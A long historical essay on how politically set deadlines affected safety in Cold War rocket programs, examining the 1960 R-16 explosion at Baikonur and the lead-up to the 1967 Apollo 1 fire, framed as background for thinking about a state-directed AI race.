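# Political deadlines and safety in state rocket and missile programs, and what they suggest about a state-directed AI race

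## Crash programs, political deadlines and how a date can affect safety

A crash program is a project to which a government gives exceptional money and priority so that it finishes much sooner than it normally would. The Soviet Union and the United States ran several during the Cold War, first to build intercontinental nuclear missiles and then to send people into orbit and to the Moon. Four state rocket programs suffered disasters while their staff worked to dates or launch rates that leaders had chosen for political reasons: the Soviet R-16 missile in 1960, the American Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, the Soviet N1 moon rocket between 1969 and 1972, and the American Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

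In the usual account of such accidents, leaders wanted to meet a date, engineers warned them, and the leaders overruled the engineers. If that account is right, it is a fairly direct warning about a state-directed AI race, meaning a competition between countries in which governments set the goals, dates or conditions of advanced AI development. The two questions are therefore whether leaders' dates caused these accidents and whether governments that hurry AI would repeat them. "The deadline caused it" can mean several quite different things, so the first question requires defining some terms.

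### Deadlines, pressure and margin

A political deadline is a date or rate of work that leaders set according to what they want to show or prevent, not an estimate of how long the work will take. A deadline can be political and still be achievable.

Schedule pressure is the effect of a date or rate on the people doing the work, whether or not anyone gives an order. It can involve open threats. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* (Barry, 1996) recounts how Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, summoned and threatened an official, S. A. Afanasyev, in the early 1950s because rocket engines were being produced too slowly, then assigned him two "bodyguards" who reported on him. Schedule pressure can also lead an engineer who knows the launch date to keep a doubt to himself until he has better numbers.

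Schedule margin is time that planners keep free for problems they do not yet know about. Suppose a program consists of twenty steps in a row, and each has a one-in-ten chance of running a month late. The chance that nothing runs late is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent, so a plan with no margin misses its date roughly seven times out of eight, even if nobody makes a mistake. Two months of margin raise the chance of keeping the date to about 68 percent, and four months to about 96 percent. These figures treat the delays as independent, but one late part tends to hold up several steps, so the figures for the longer margins are too high. Once the margin is gone, somebody has to move the date, spend more, deliver less, or take time from the safety work.

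### Why Cold War governments set such dates

The same rockets could carry nuclear weapons or spacecraft, so a space flight doubled as a military demonstration. Barry notes that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regularly pointed out in 1961 that an intercontinental missile had carried the first cosmonauts and that a nuclear weapon could easily take the capsule's place. Barry concludes that the Soviet crewed program was essentially political and that a handful of top Party leaders controlled it for their own domestic and international ends.

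Many of the dates came from rivalry, though leaders did not always propose them. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) traces the first satellite back to a plan for an orbiting observatory weighing more than a ton. By late 1956 the observatory was behind schedule, and Sergei Korolev, the designer in charge, feared that the Americans would launch first. He wrongly believed that they had already tried once in secret. To make up the lost time, he asked the government in January 1957 for permission to launch two much smaller satellites between April and June. He argued for these dates by pointing to the Americans, who had promised a satellite for an international research year that would begin soon after. The government agreed, provided that his new missile, the R-7, first made one or two fully successful flights. Sputnik went up on 4 October, months later than Korolev had proposed but still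 ahead of the Americans.

Other deadlines came from anniversaries. The main Soviet holiday, 7 November, marked the Bolshevik Revolution. Barry, drawing on the memoirs of the aircraft designer Aleksandr Yakovlev, describes an order to have at least ten each of two new jet fighters ready to fly over Red Square on that day in 1946. The two design bureaus had about two and a half months, and each got a deputy minister to help. They met the deadline, but fog kept the aircraft on the ground.

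A deadline can be useful to the people who have to meet it, which is one reason to be careful about assuming that leaders impose dates on unwilling engineers. *Project Apollo* (Seamans, 2005), a memoir by NASA's general manager for most of the 1960s, describes President Kennedy asking James Webb, the head of NASA, in 1962 whether the Moon landing was the agency's top priority. Webb said it was not, and that the prime objective was preeminence in space. Even so, Apollo at its peak took 32 percent of the federal research and development budget, and Webb defended that funding by telling congressional committees that even a small cut would lose the chance of a landing within the decade.

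### Who could stop a launch

In the Soviet system, a chief designer ran each design bureau and was responsible for what it built, but a State Commission approved the launches. Each commission was a temporary body of officials, officers and designers that also supervised the testing of a missile or spacecraft. According to *The State commissions for the rockets and satellites programs in Soviet Union* (Lardier, 2018), the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers appointed each commission by decree, beginning in 1947 with one for captured German V-2 rockets.

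By Siddiqi's count, the commission for the R-7 had fourteen members, six of them chief designers. Korolev was both deputy chairman and "technical leader". The commission was also the main channel through which news of the tests reached Party leaders. It did much more than take a final vote, and a letter of 10 April 1957 in the archive of the Wilson Center (1957) describes systematic preparation since the previous August and the dispatch of 450 specialists to the test range. Its chairman, Vasily Ryabikov, was an industrial official who oversaw the whole missile industry, which makes it an exception to Barry's account of such commissions as a military check on the designers, chaired by a senior officer. The chairman's role matters for safety because an official who answers for producing a weapon on time has a reason to want it launched, whereas an officer who will have to use it has a reason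 to want it to work.

A chief designer who thought his part wasn't ready could say so, but his colleagues could outvote him. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet and Russian spaceflight, officials considering the first crewed Soyuz flight in 1967 reported on the readiness of their systems, and a majority voted to go ahead despite one participant's doubts. The decision then went to the responsible ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission, which both endorsed it, and to the Central Committee.

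NASA spread the decision across many more desks. It relied on private contractors to build most of the hardware and on its own field centers to manage them, and Harold Finger, a former NASA executive, insists in his foreword to Seamans that ultimate responsibility always stayed inside the agency. By the Shuttle years it had a formal procedure, the flight readiness review, a chain of meetings in which contractors and managers certify that a vehicle is fit to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out the chain in its 1986 report:

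- At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their own hardware was ready.
- At Level III, project managers at the Johnson and Marshall centers received those certificates, while the Kennedy center reviewed launch support.
- At Level II, the Shuttle program manager at Johnson took endorsements from every part of the program.
- At Level I, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired a final review about two weeks before launch.

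A management team then took charge 48 hours before liftoff and held one more meeting the day before launch, partly to hear about new problems. Managers could also grant a waiver, formal permission to proceed without meeting a safety requirement.

In principle, a refusal at any level could hold up a launch. A contractor's refusal carried particular weight. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, testified that a senior colleague had said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. But the people at the top could act only on what the levels below sent them. In a Soviet State Commission, by contrast, the designers, officers and officials sat in one room. One might therefore expect Soviet objections to be heard and outvoted, and American ones to be lost before they reached the top, though four accidents are too few to test this properly.

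### Four ways a date changes safety work

A date can affect safety only by changing what people do, and it can do this in four fairly distinct ways. The examples are invented.

The most obvious way a deadline can affect safety is by leading people to drop tests. For example, a team with six weeks left for eight one-week tests might skip the two that earlier models always passed. Integrated tests, which run a complete stage or system rather than its separate parts, are the most at risk. They cannot start until every part has arrived, so each earlier delay reduces the time left for them. However, programs also drop tests to save money, so a missing test is evidence of the deadline's effect only if there is some sign that time was the reason.

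People can also keep every task but do several at the same time. For example, painters might spray solvent-based paint in a hangar while welders finish the roof above them, because the schedule doesn't allow a separate day for each job. Each job may be safe by its own rules, but those rules assume that the other job is not going on. Overlap also tends to put more people near the hazard.

A deadline can also have a subtler effect, which is to shift the burden of proof. If an engineer points out that nobody has run a pump for more than an hour, her manager may ask her to show that it will break in the second hour. Ordinarily, someone would have to show that it will keep working. Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the Shuttle contractor Morton Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission that his company had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly.

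Switching the burden of proof can change the outcome even when the evidence stays the same. Say the tests put the chance of failure between one in a thousand and one in ten, and everyone agrees that the highest acceptable risk is one in a hundred. The launch stops if its supporters must prove that the risk is below that limit, but goes ahead if objectors must prove that it is above. The greater the uncertainty, the more the result depends on who has to prove their case. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, an engineer who once had to argue the objector's side calls that burden of proof unachievable.

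Finally, people can stop passing bad news to their superiors. A foreman reports that the wiring is nearly finished, his director writes "finished", and the minister reads that the vehicle is ready. This can happen without an outright lie if each person expects trouble for being late and trusts that the work will be finished before anyone notices. Fear makes this worse, though leaders who rule by fear sometimes know it. Barry argues that Beria's watchers gave Stalin sources of information outside the formal reporting system. NASA's senior managers instead made a practice of encouraging reports of new problems right up to launch, but this does little if people lower down have already decided that a problem is not worth mentioning.

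All of this also happens in ordinary companies with ordinary delivery dates, and a program can do any of it without having an accident. A skipped test is therefore evidence that a political deadline contributed to an accident only if the test would have caught the fault and was skipped because of the deadline.

### Overrides, blocked objections and unrecognized hazards

An override is a decision to proceed made by someone who has heard a specific safety objection, meaning one that names a part, a procedure or a condition. A general complaint about speed doesn't count, because almost every large project has someone who thinks it is going too fast, and any such complaint can look like a prediction in hindsight.

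A blocked objection is one that somebody made but that did not reach the person who decided. An unrecognized hazard is a danger that the people in charge of an operation did not treat as one when they approved it, even if someone elsewhere knew about it or had written it down.

Only the override fits the usual story of leaders overruling engineers. These categories can overlap, because a middle manager in a chain of approvals can override an engineer and not tell senior leaders, so that the same objection is overridden at one level and blocked at the next. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Giving the objector a veto, or taking the decision away from whoever suffers most from a delay, helps prevent overrides. A veto doesn't help when the objection never reaches senior leaders, so engineers need another way to reach them. Neither remedy helps with a hazard that nobody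 in charge has recognized, but more testing or outsiders who do not share the program's habits might reveal it.

### What to ask of each case

We can ask five questions about every accident: who set the date, what exactly the objection was (if there was one), who heard it, whether more time would have revealed the fault, and how much time the program lost because of the accident.

Who set a date is often less obvious than it looks, as Korolev's satellite shows. A head of state may name a year, an agency may turn it into a month, and a contractor may promise a particular week to keep the work. Blaming "the deadline" is too vague unless we know which of these dates put pressure on the people at the launch pad.

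The answers about objections depend heavily on the sources. For *Challenger*, participants testified publicly within weeks of the accident and contradicted one another. The Soviet evidence is mostly later and more partial. Siddiqi warns that censorship prevented an impartial account before 1988, and that participants have since kept promoting contradictory versions of the same events. A designer who writes decades later that he warned everybody may be telling the truth, but he also has a reputation to protect, so a document from the time should count for more.

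Whether more time would have helped is the hardest question to settle, because it concerns something that did not happen. Extra months reveal a fault only if somebody uses them to look in the right place. The case against the deadline is strong if the program dropped a scheduled test that would have found the fault in order to meet the date. If nobody had planned such a test or seen a need for one, a later launch might only have delayed the accident.

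Even a leader who cares only about finishing first has reason to compare the delay an accident caused with the time the shortcut saved. Counting the months without flights can overstate the delay, because engineers often use the pause to finish other work that was already late.

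## 1960: the R-16 missile explosion at Baikonur

On the evening of 24 October 1960, a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan while about 250 people were working or standing around it. At least 92 people died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's Strategic Missile Forces and chaired the State Commission for the missile. The usual account is partly right to present the accident as the plainest example of a leader who killed his own engineers to meet a deadline, but it overstates how much he moved the date, and the missile's designers were also in a hurry.

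### Why Khrushchev wanted the R-16

The Soviet Union already had an intercontinental missile, Korolev's R-7, but it was a poor weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the missile, so they had to fuel it just before firing. Preparation took more than 20 hours, according to a history by a Baikonur veteran published by the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, and an enemy could destroy the missile on its pad during that time. Soviet factories were not mass-producing missiles that could reach America, although Khrushchev was boasting at the time that they turned out rockets like sausages.

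Mikhail Yangel, a chief designer in Dnepropetrovsk and a rival of Korolev, offered a much better missile, the R-16. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile* lists its advantages: its propellants could stay in the tanks, its body was compact enough for an underground silo, and its guidance system did not need a network of ground stations. Khrushchev heard Yangel's report on the design and replied, "This is what we need," according to Universe Magazine's *Black day at the Baikonur Cosmodrome*.

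The new propellants, a form of hydrazine as the fuel and an oxidizer based on nitric acid, brought a new danger. They ignite on contact and corrode the seals in pumps and valves, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*. An engine that uses them needs no igniter, which is convenient in flight, but a valve opened by mistake on the ground can start it. The fumes are also poisonous, and American crews who handled similar propellants had orders to run if they saw a red cloud.

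Because of the corrosion, Yangel's engineers sealed the tanks off from the engines with membranes. Small explosive charges would burst the membranes about an hour before launch. After that, the propellants could reach the engine seals, and the crew had only a short time to fire the missile.

### Who moved the date

The claim that Nedelin abandoned a reasonable schedule comes from Boris Chertok, a rocket designer who worked for Korolev. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) summarizes the account in Chertok's history *Rockets and People*. In that account, the R-16 was ahead of schedule, with a first launch due in July 1961, when Nedelin announced that he would launch it by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Revolution. The new deadline was about eight months earlier than the planned launch.

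The government's decrees do not fit this account very well. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *R-16* cites a decree that set the start of flight tests for June 1961, which is probably where Chertok's date came from. But in May 1959, with international tension rising, the government ordered Yangel's bureau to speed up. Missilery.info's *R-16 strategic missile system with 8K64 missile (R-16U/8K64U)* reports that this later decree required flight tests by the end of 1960 and mass production in 1962. Universe Magazine says the first flight was due in the fourth quarter of 1960.

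A launch in late October was therefore within the period that the government had ordered seventeen months earlier. By aiming for the 7 November holiday instead of the end of the year, Nedelin shortened the schedule by at most eight weeks. The 1959 decree caused most of the shortening that Chertok blames on him.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the fullest reconstruction in English, describes both Nedelin and Yangel as hoping to give Khrushchev a successful test as a holiday present. In September, Yangel authorized delivery of the first missile to Baikonur despite many unsolved technical problems. The State Commission, with Yangel as a deputy chairman and technical manager, met on 3 October and set the launch for 23 October. Khrushchev personally signed the list of the commission's members, but none of these accounts describes him asking for a launch by the anniversary.

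Eight weeks still mattered because the program had already used up its spare time. In August, engineers fired the first stage on a test stand, and its exhaust wrecked the tray that deflected the flame. Missilery.info reports that there was no time to repair the stand, so the commission in charge settled for that single firing. It then ran three tests of the second stage and cleared the missile for flight. The commission clearly dropped tests to save time, but more firings would mainly have tested the engines, and a fault in the control system caused the explosion. Skipping the firings may have caused problems later, since first-stage engines failed in three of the 22 test flights of 1961.

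### Fueling and the first failures

The missile reached Baikonur on 26 September. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, military and civilian specialists tested it from morning until late at night, and factory workers modified it overnight. Most of the problems were in the new flight control system, which came from Boris Konoplev's bureau in Kharkiv. Managers declared this round of testing complete on the evening of 20 October, and the missile was on the pad by nine the next morning.

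The crew fueled the R-16 on 23 October for a launch at 19:00. Anyone without a task was supposed to leave the pad before fueling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. At around the same time, the crew found propellant leaking at 142 to 145 drops a minute, perhaps half a litre an hour. The technical managers called the leak acceptable as long as somebody contained it, and assigned the job to men from a chemical unit.

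At 18:00 the crew began to burst the membranes. They planned to start with those on the oxidizer side, check for leaks, and then burst those on the fuel side. They had no instrument to detect whether a membrane had burst, so men climbed into the dark tail of the missile to listen. They expected a sound from the second stage, high above them, but heard one close by. A few seconds later there was a bright flash and a smell of burnt gunpowder.

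They inspected the compartment with portable lamps and found that the command had burst a fuel membrane in the first stage instead of an oxidizer membrane in the second. Soot showed that the explosive charges on the valves of one first-stage engine had also fired without a command. A distributor supplying the missile's electric power had failed too, and late that evening specialists found a wire inside it whose insulation had melted through.

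The burst membrane meant that the missile could stay fueled for no more than two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, a fueled R-16 had only 24 hours before its seals began to fail. A two-day limit would have given the team until the evening of 25 October, but a 24-hour limit would have already passed when the missile exploded.

### The proposal to drain the missile

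The obvious alternative was to drain the propellants. General Konstantin Gerchik, the head of the test range, later claimed that his team had proposed doing this and removing the missile from the pad, but was refused. According to RussianSpaceWeb, some reports say Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also says Nedelin refused when workers suggested draining the missile.

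If this is accurate, Nedelin overrode a safety objection. But Gerchik was responsible for safety on the range, so he had a motive to recall that he had objected. In the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, whose author arrived at Baikonur only in 1964, the technical leadership told an emergency meeting that same evening that the spent charges could be replaced on the pad without draining the propellants, and the military agreed and moved the launch to 19:00 the next day. Both versions could be true if different people spoke at different moments, but in the second the dangerous plan came from the designers.

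Draining the missile would have been dangerous and slow. No procedure existed, so the crew would have had to invent a way to remove more than 120 tons of poisonous liquid from a leaking missile. The factory would then have had to take the engines apart and replace every seal. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month.

Delaying the launch to late November would still have met the government's deadline of the end of 1960 but missed the holiday, which is the best evidence that the holiday affected the decision. The deadline did not force anyone to repair a fueled missile, but the holiday made doing so more attractive, as did Nedelin's apparent view that a weapon's crew should learn to manage without draining the missile.

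The team stopped work for the night. Many retellings say the repairs continued until morning, but RussianSpaceWeb reports that the managers took a break, and the Kyiv account also dates the dangerous replacement of the power distributor to 24 October.

### The last hours

On 24 October the engineers no longer trusted the control panel to burst the remaining membranes, so they used separate power sources instead. At its last meeting that afternoon, the State Commission heard that faults in the panel's design and manufacture had caused the previous day's false commands, and it approved a precaution against further false commands.

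The precaution involved the programming current distributor, a device that switches on the missile's systems in a fixed order. A series of tests had left it in the position it would normally reach after launch, so someone had to turn it back to zero. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account, the Commission scheduled this for 30 minutes before launch and did not consider that the onboard batteries would already be connected by then.

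In RussianSpaceWeb's less formal account, people in the command bunker noticed the wrong setting only after the batteries on both stages had come on. A witness quoted in the memoirs of Khrushchev's son Sergei overheard someone ask whether to move the distributor to zero and someone else reply, "Go ahead." Whether the Commission planned the reset or the bunker crew improvised it, nobody seems to have objected, and the people in charge treated it as a routine correction without recognizing the hazard. The Kyiv version is more troubling because in it the Commission approved the fatal step to make the launch safer.

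Work on the pad was badly crowded by then, with technicians running several tests and launch preparations at the same time. By one account, the only copy of the wiring diagram for the missile's complex electrical system was missing because the guards had not let the engineer carrying it onto the pad. But they had let in Yevgeny Ostashev, who ran testing for a different missile and had come to get Nedelin's signature on some paperwork.

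At 18:45, this is roughly what happened:

1. The batteries were supplying power to the second stage.
2. The second-stage membranes were open, so only a valve kept the propellants out of the engine's combustion chamber.
3. Someone turned the distributor back towards zero, and on the way it passed the position that opened this valve. The designers had included that command as a backup for starting the engine in flight.
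4. The second-stage engine started while it was still sitting on top of the first stage.
5. Its flame burned through the tanks below, and all the propellant in the missile caught fire.

Turning the distributor would not have opened the valve if the batteries had been disconnected. Even with the valve open, intact membranes would have kept the propellants from reaching the engine.

The fireball was up to 120 meters across. People on the service platforms hung burning from their safety harnesses or jumped into the fire. People on the ground who ran had to get over a fence and cross melting tar. The explosions lasted about 20 seconds and the fire about two hours.

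Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette a few minutes before the explosion. Two colleagues, Iosifyan and Bogomolov, went with him. According to RussianSpaceWeb's account of Chertok's memoirs, they hoped to persuade him to delay the launch again. So half an hour before the scheduled launch, some people on the pad still had doubts and were looking for a private moment to raise them.

### Nedelin on the pad

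The Commission had a viewing terrace 800 meters from the missile, and Nedelin was there on the afternoon of 24 October. When he heard of another 30-minute delay, he had himself driven to the pad to find out what was going on, and his subordinates followed. Gerchik ordered a chair for him, and he sat 15 to 20 meters from the fueled missile. When someone suggested that he leave, he reportedly asked what there was to be afraid of and whether he was not an officer.

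Gerchik and R. M. Grigoryants, who headed the directorate testing the R-16, both had the authority to clear the pad. According to RussianSpaceWeb, neither felt able to enforce the rule in front of Nedelin, their superior. Once Nedelin stayed, a lieutenant colonel like Grigoryants could hardly order other senior officials away. Nedelin's defenders say he went to the pad out of dedication, while other veterans say he only distracted the people working there.

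Nedelin's conduct counts against the idea that an officer makes a more careful chairman than an industrial official. He represented the customer, chaired the body that approved the launch, and commanded the men who were supposed to enforce the safety rules, so nobody at Baikonur was in a position to stop him.

Whether anyone in Moscow was pushing Nedelin is much less certain. Eyewitnesses say that he received at least two calls that day on the special line from the Kremlin, asking when the R-16 would fly, and that Khrushchev himself may have been the caller. This evidence is second-hand, because bystanders can see a marshal take a call but usually have to rely on him to learn who called and what he wanted, and Nedelin was dead within hours. Encyclopedia Astronautica notes that Khrushchev mentions the disaster in his memoirs but does not hint at any role he may have played.

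The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account adds that Nedelin reported to Khrushchev on the preparations every day. If so, a call asking for news would have been fairly normal, but it would also have reminded Nedelin, during yet another delay, that the country's leader was waiting. The evidence shows that Khrushchev was paying close attention, but not that he ordered anyone to hurry.

### How many people died

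The best-documented death toll is 92. A list that the acting head of the range signed on 27 and 28 October names 74 dead, 57 of them military and 17 civilian, and counts 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, bringing the total to 90, and searchers then found the bodies of two soldiers outside the perimeter of the launch site.

Other death tolls are common. The Russian Emergencies Ministry's *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024) gives 78 as the official figure and also cites Chertok's figure of 126. NOVA reports at least 91 deaths, and The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150.

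Some of these figures differ only because of when the counting stopped. Counts based on the October list give 74 deaths, and those that add later deaths give 90 or more. The higher estimates are harder to check. The fire left many bodies unrecognizable, and searchers identified Nedelin by a medal and Konoplev by his height, so an early count could have missed people. But the list includes names and ranks down to the privates, and the military knew which of its men had not come back. Ninety-two is probably close, though the secrecy that followed makes it hard to rule out a higher number.

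### The inquiry and the next launch

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, to Baikonur with a team of investigators. They arrived on the morning of 25 October. Sergei Khrushchev writes that his father warned them not to rush to judgment.

In their report, quoted by RussianSpaceWeb, the investigators concluded that the direct cause was a design flaw in the control system. The flaw, which no earlier test had revealed, allowed the valve that started the second-stage engine to open during preparations on the ground. They added that the crew could have avoided the fire by resetting the distributor before turning on the onboard power. They also criticized the test managers for being too confident that such a complex vehicle was safe and for making decisions without thorough analysis.

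Brezhnev told the staff that the commission did not intend to punish anybody. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. This was humane and may have made survivors more willing to talk. It was also convenient, since Konoplev, whose bureau had designed the faulty system, and Nedelin, who had run the test, were both dead. The investigators included Dmitry Ustinov and Konstantin Rudnev, senior officials who helped run the missile industry. They were unlikely to dwell on the government's own deadlines, and the findings reported by RussianSpaceWeb do not mention them.

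The commission sensibly recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. But it also wanted the damaged pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and planned to resume testing in November.

That proved impossible. Yangel was in hospital, and two of his deputies were dead, along with Konoplev and Grigoryants. Lieutenant General Andrei Sokolov, the head of a military research institute, took over the State Commission. He made a named person responsible for each technical problem and had the staff document every operation in the assembly building. Konoplev's bureau upgraded the control system under a new director. The second missile arrived on 1 January 1961 and took off on 2 February, 101 days after the explosion.

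The detailed launch log at RussianSpaceWeb records that the second stage lost directional control 165 seconds into this flight and that the missile crashed 530 kilometers north of Tomsk, in Siberia, although several histories, including the Federation of American Scientists' *R-16*, call the flight a success. Only two of the first twelve flights in 1961 went more or less normally, compared with eight of the last ten. The military formally accepted the missile on 20 October 1961, eight days before the final test flight, so the hurry continued after Nedelin's death.

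The explosion also delayed the first human spaceflight, which the leadership had planned for December 1960. Nedelin had also chaired the State Commission for that flight, and several design bureaus worked on both projects.

### Twenty-nine years of secrecy

On 26 October, Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in an airplane crash. They mentioned no other victims, and officials advised the families of the dead to tell the same story. Secrecy also affected the treatment of the survivors. When the first of them arrived at the local hospital, officials would not say which chemical had poisoned them, and doctors had to ask several times before the military identified it.

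An Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion in December 1960 and named three of the victims. Western experts argued for decades about what had blown up, and one popular theory was a failed Mars mission. The Space Review reports that the CIA had connected the explosion with the R-16 by October 1965. Soviet readers learned the truth only in 1989, when the magazine *Ogonyok* published an account.

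The people who built Soviet rockets knew about the accident despite the secrecy, since many of them had lost colleagues. But the secrecy spared the leadership public questions about the schedule. It also meant that the evidence came from memoirs published thirty years later, when most of the people who had made the decisions could no longer answer.

### Did the deadline cause the explosion?

The control system could start the second stage on the ground, and this design fault would have been just as dangerous in July 1961. More time before the launch would have revealed it only if somebody had thought to turn the distributor with the batteries connected, preferably on an empty missile. The commission found that every earlier test had missed the problem, which suggests that nobody had planned to do this. The rush throughout the program may have contributed to the fault, because the government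 had created Konoplev's bureau for this missile and given everyone very tight deadlines. A slower program might have produced a better control system, but there is no way to be sure.

The sources conflict on whether haste also explains the live batteries. RussianSpaceWeb says they were switched on early, and cites one source that attributes this to worry about how they would perform in the cold. The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute account treats connecting them an hour before launch as normal procedure. The membranes were also due to be open by then. If the Kyiv account is right, the second stage was live at that moment as planned, and the reset was the departure from the plan. In that case, haste explains why the crew made this correction during the countdown instead of stopping to ask what it would do.

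The team at Baikonur had a strong reason to stop. A day earlier, the same control equipment had fired the wrong charges on a fully fueled missile. The team responded by replacing parts. If it could have accepted a month's delay, it might have treated the failure as proof that it did not understand the wiring.

The evidence against the deadline is strongest for the number of deaths. An explosion on a cleared pad would have destroyed a missile and perhaps killed a few people. The 1961 log lists no deaths in any of the 22 flights, although one missile fell 500 meters from a launch pad and another came down within 10 kilometers. In October 1960, overlapping repairs and checks kept technicians close to the missile, and impatience over a half-hour delay brought Nedelin and his followers there too. But Nedelin's rank also mattered. He had the same access to the pad during fueling the day before,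 and a marshal who thought it unsoldierly to leave might have sat beside the missile even without a holiday deadline.

Refusing to drain the missile didn't even save time. Draining it would have delayed the program by at least a month, and the explosion delayed it by more than three. But the R-16 still went on duty on 1 November 1961, before the year the 1959 decree had set for mass production. A leader who looked only at the schedule could conclude that the refusal had set the program back about ten weeks.

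## 1961 to 1967: Kennedy's deadline and the Apollo 1 fire

On the evening of 27 January 1967, a fire in the cabin of an Apollo spacecraft killed the astronauts Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee on a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They were rehearsing the countdown for a flight that NASA planned to launch in mid-February and later named Apollo 1. The rocket beneath them held no fuel, and the crew and engineers thought the test was one of the safer ones, whereas the people around the R-16 at Baikonur had known that a fueled missile was dangerous.

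### From the end of the decade to a delivery date

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The goal was technically feasible when he set it, according to *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences.

A deadline more than eight years away puts little pressure on people's daily work, so NASA and its contractors had to set nearer ones. The most important contractor here was North American Aviation in California, which built Apollo's command module, where the crew lived; the service module behind it; and the second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. At the start of each program, the company and NASA agreed on milestones, performance requirements and costs, and NASA treated these as commitments.

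George Mueller, who joined NASA in the autumn of 1963 to run human spaceflight, restructured Apollo around a schedule he thought was achievable. Each flight had a number and a planned month, and each spacecraft had a matching delivery date. Mueller first planned to put a crew on flight 203, then moved them to 204 to give North American, the spacecraft's builder, more time. In December 1965 he expected flight 204 to launch in October 1966 but already doubted that North American could be ready.

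By January 1967 the Apollo 1 launch had slipped to February. Almost three years remained before the end of 1969, so another month or two of delay would not have made NASA miss Kennedy's deadline. But the Saturn V and the lunar lander had not yet flown, and every delay to the early flights left less time to test them.

### The Phillips review

By late 1965 Mueller had lost patience with North American. At his request, Major General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director at NASA headquarters, took a team to the company for two weeks. The *Phillips Report* (1965) attributed the visit to North American's "continual failure" to make the progress that Apollo needed.

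The spacecraft for the first crew had slipped by more than a year, although NASA had revised the schedule several times and dropped seven other vehicles from it. The company had rescheduled the rocket stage's all-systems test firing five times. Its cost estimate for ten of these stages had more than tripled, and it now expected a reduced spacecraft program to cost more than the larger one it replaced.

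Phillips's team linked much of this to poor work. Inspectors rejected so many parts that the factory had to redo a lot of its work, and NASA's inspectors kept finding faults that the company's own had missed. North American also shipped hardware with thousands of hours of work still to do. Mueller wrote separately to the company's president, Leland Atwood, about a test stage that had arrived with about 21,000 hours of unfinished work, which had since grown to more than 50,000. He wrote that he had "absolutely no confidence" that the company would keep its future commitments.

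In the review, Phillips complained that North American was too slow. He wanted the company to finish hardware before shipping it, coordinate its schedules and inspect its own work properly. These changes would have made the spacecraft safer, but his purpose was to get Apollo back on schedule, and he did not suggest changing the date of the landing. He does not discuss fire in the cabin in the main text of his report, but he does warn there that "delayed and compromised" ground tests might leave NASA without fully qualified vehicles, which is a safety problem as well as a scheduling one.

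Atwood described the company's response at a May 1967 hearing, printed in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967). He had formed company-wide teams to carry out the recommendations and sent the spacecraft division a new chief inspector and a new factory manager, but he kept its head in place until after the fire. Phillips returned in April 1966 and found enough progress that he did not repeat the review.

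NASA did not tell Congress about any of this. Even Webb, NASA's head, was apparently unaware of the report until after the fire. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it in February 1967, NASA officials said they knew of no unusual report by Phillips, and the senators eventually got a copy through unofficial channels. Webb and Congress, who had the most power to relax the deadline, therefore seem to have known less about the spacecraft's condition than the people trying to meet that deadline.

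### Pure oxygen, nylon and wire

American astronauts had breathed pure oxygen in their spacecraft since the first Mercury flight in 1961. In orbit, Apollo's cabin would hold oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch (psi), about a third of normal air pressure. On the ground, the outside air would have pressed inwards on a cabin at that pressure. Technicians therefore filled it with oxygen at 16.7 psi, about 2 psi above the air outside, so that the net pressure on its walls was outwards, as it would be in space.

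This made fire far more dangerous. Ordinary air is about 21 percent oxygen, which accounts for roughly 3.1 of the 14.7 psi at sea level. In orbit, each cubic foot of the cabin would have contained about 1.6 times as much oxygen as ordinary air. On the pad it contained about 5.4 times as much, with no nitrogen to absorb some of the heat.

NASA convened a review board after the fire. The *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* describes a cabin with a lot of flammable material in it. Nylon nets hung there to catch dropped objects, and there were strips of Velcro near where the fire probably began. North American had tested 178 representative materials in oxygen and rejected 22, but it had tested them one at a time. Neither the company nor NASA had worked out how a fire would spread from one material to the next.

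The cabin also held many things that could start a fire. Dale Myers, who managed the spacecraft program at North American, told the senators that it had about 20 miles of wire. Engineers had chosen Teflon insulation because it hardly burns, but it is soft and scrapes easily. They had planned hard covers for some of the wiring on the floor, but the bundles grew as the design changed, so the engineers wrapped them in more Teflon instead. The cabin's pipes also carried a coolant that could burn and corrode wiring, and they sometimes leaked.

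NASA had serious reasons for using pure oxygen. A mixture of gases needs equipment to keep the proportions right, and the Board still considered that technology far from ready in 1967. A crew breathing nitrogen could also get the bends, in which dangerous gas bubbles form in the body, if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. But these reasons apply mainly in space. NASA might have used ordinary air on the pad, although it would then have had to replace that air with oxygen during the flight and perhaps change the suits.

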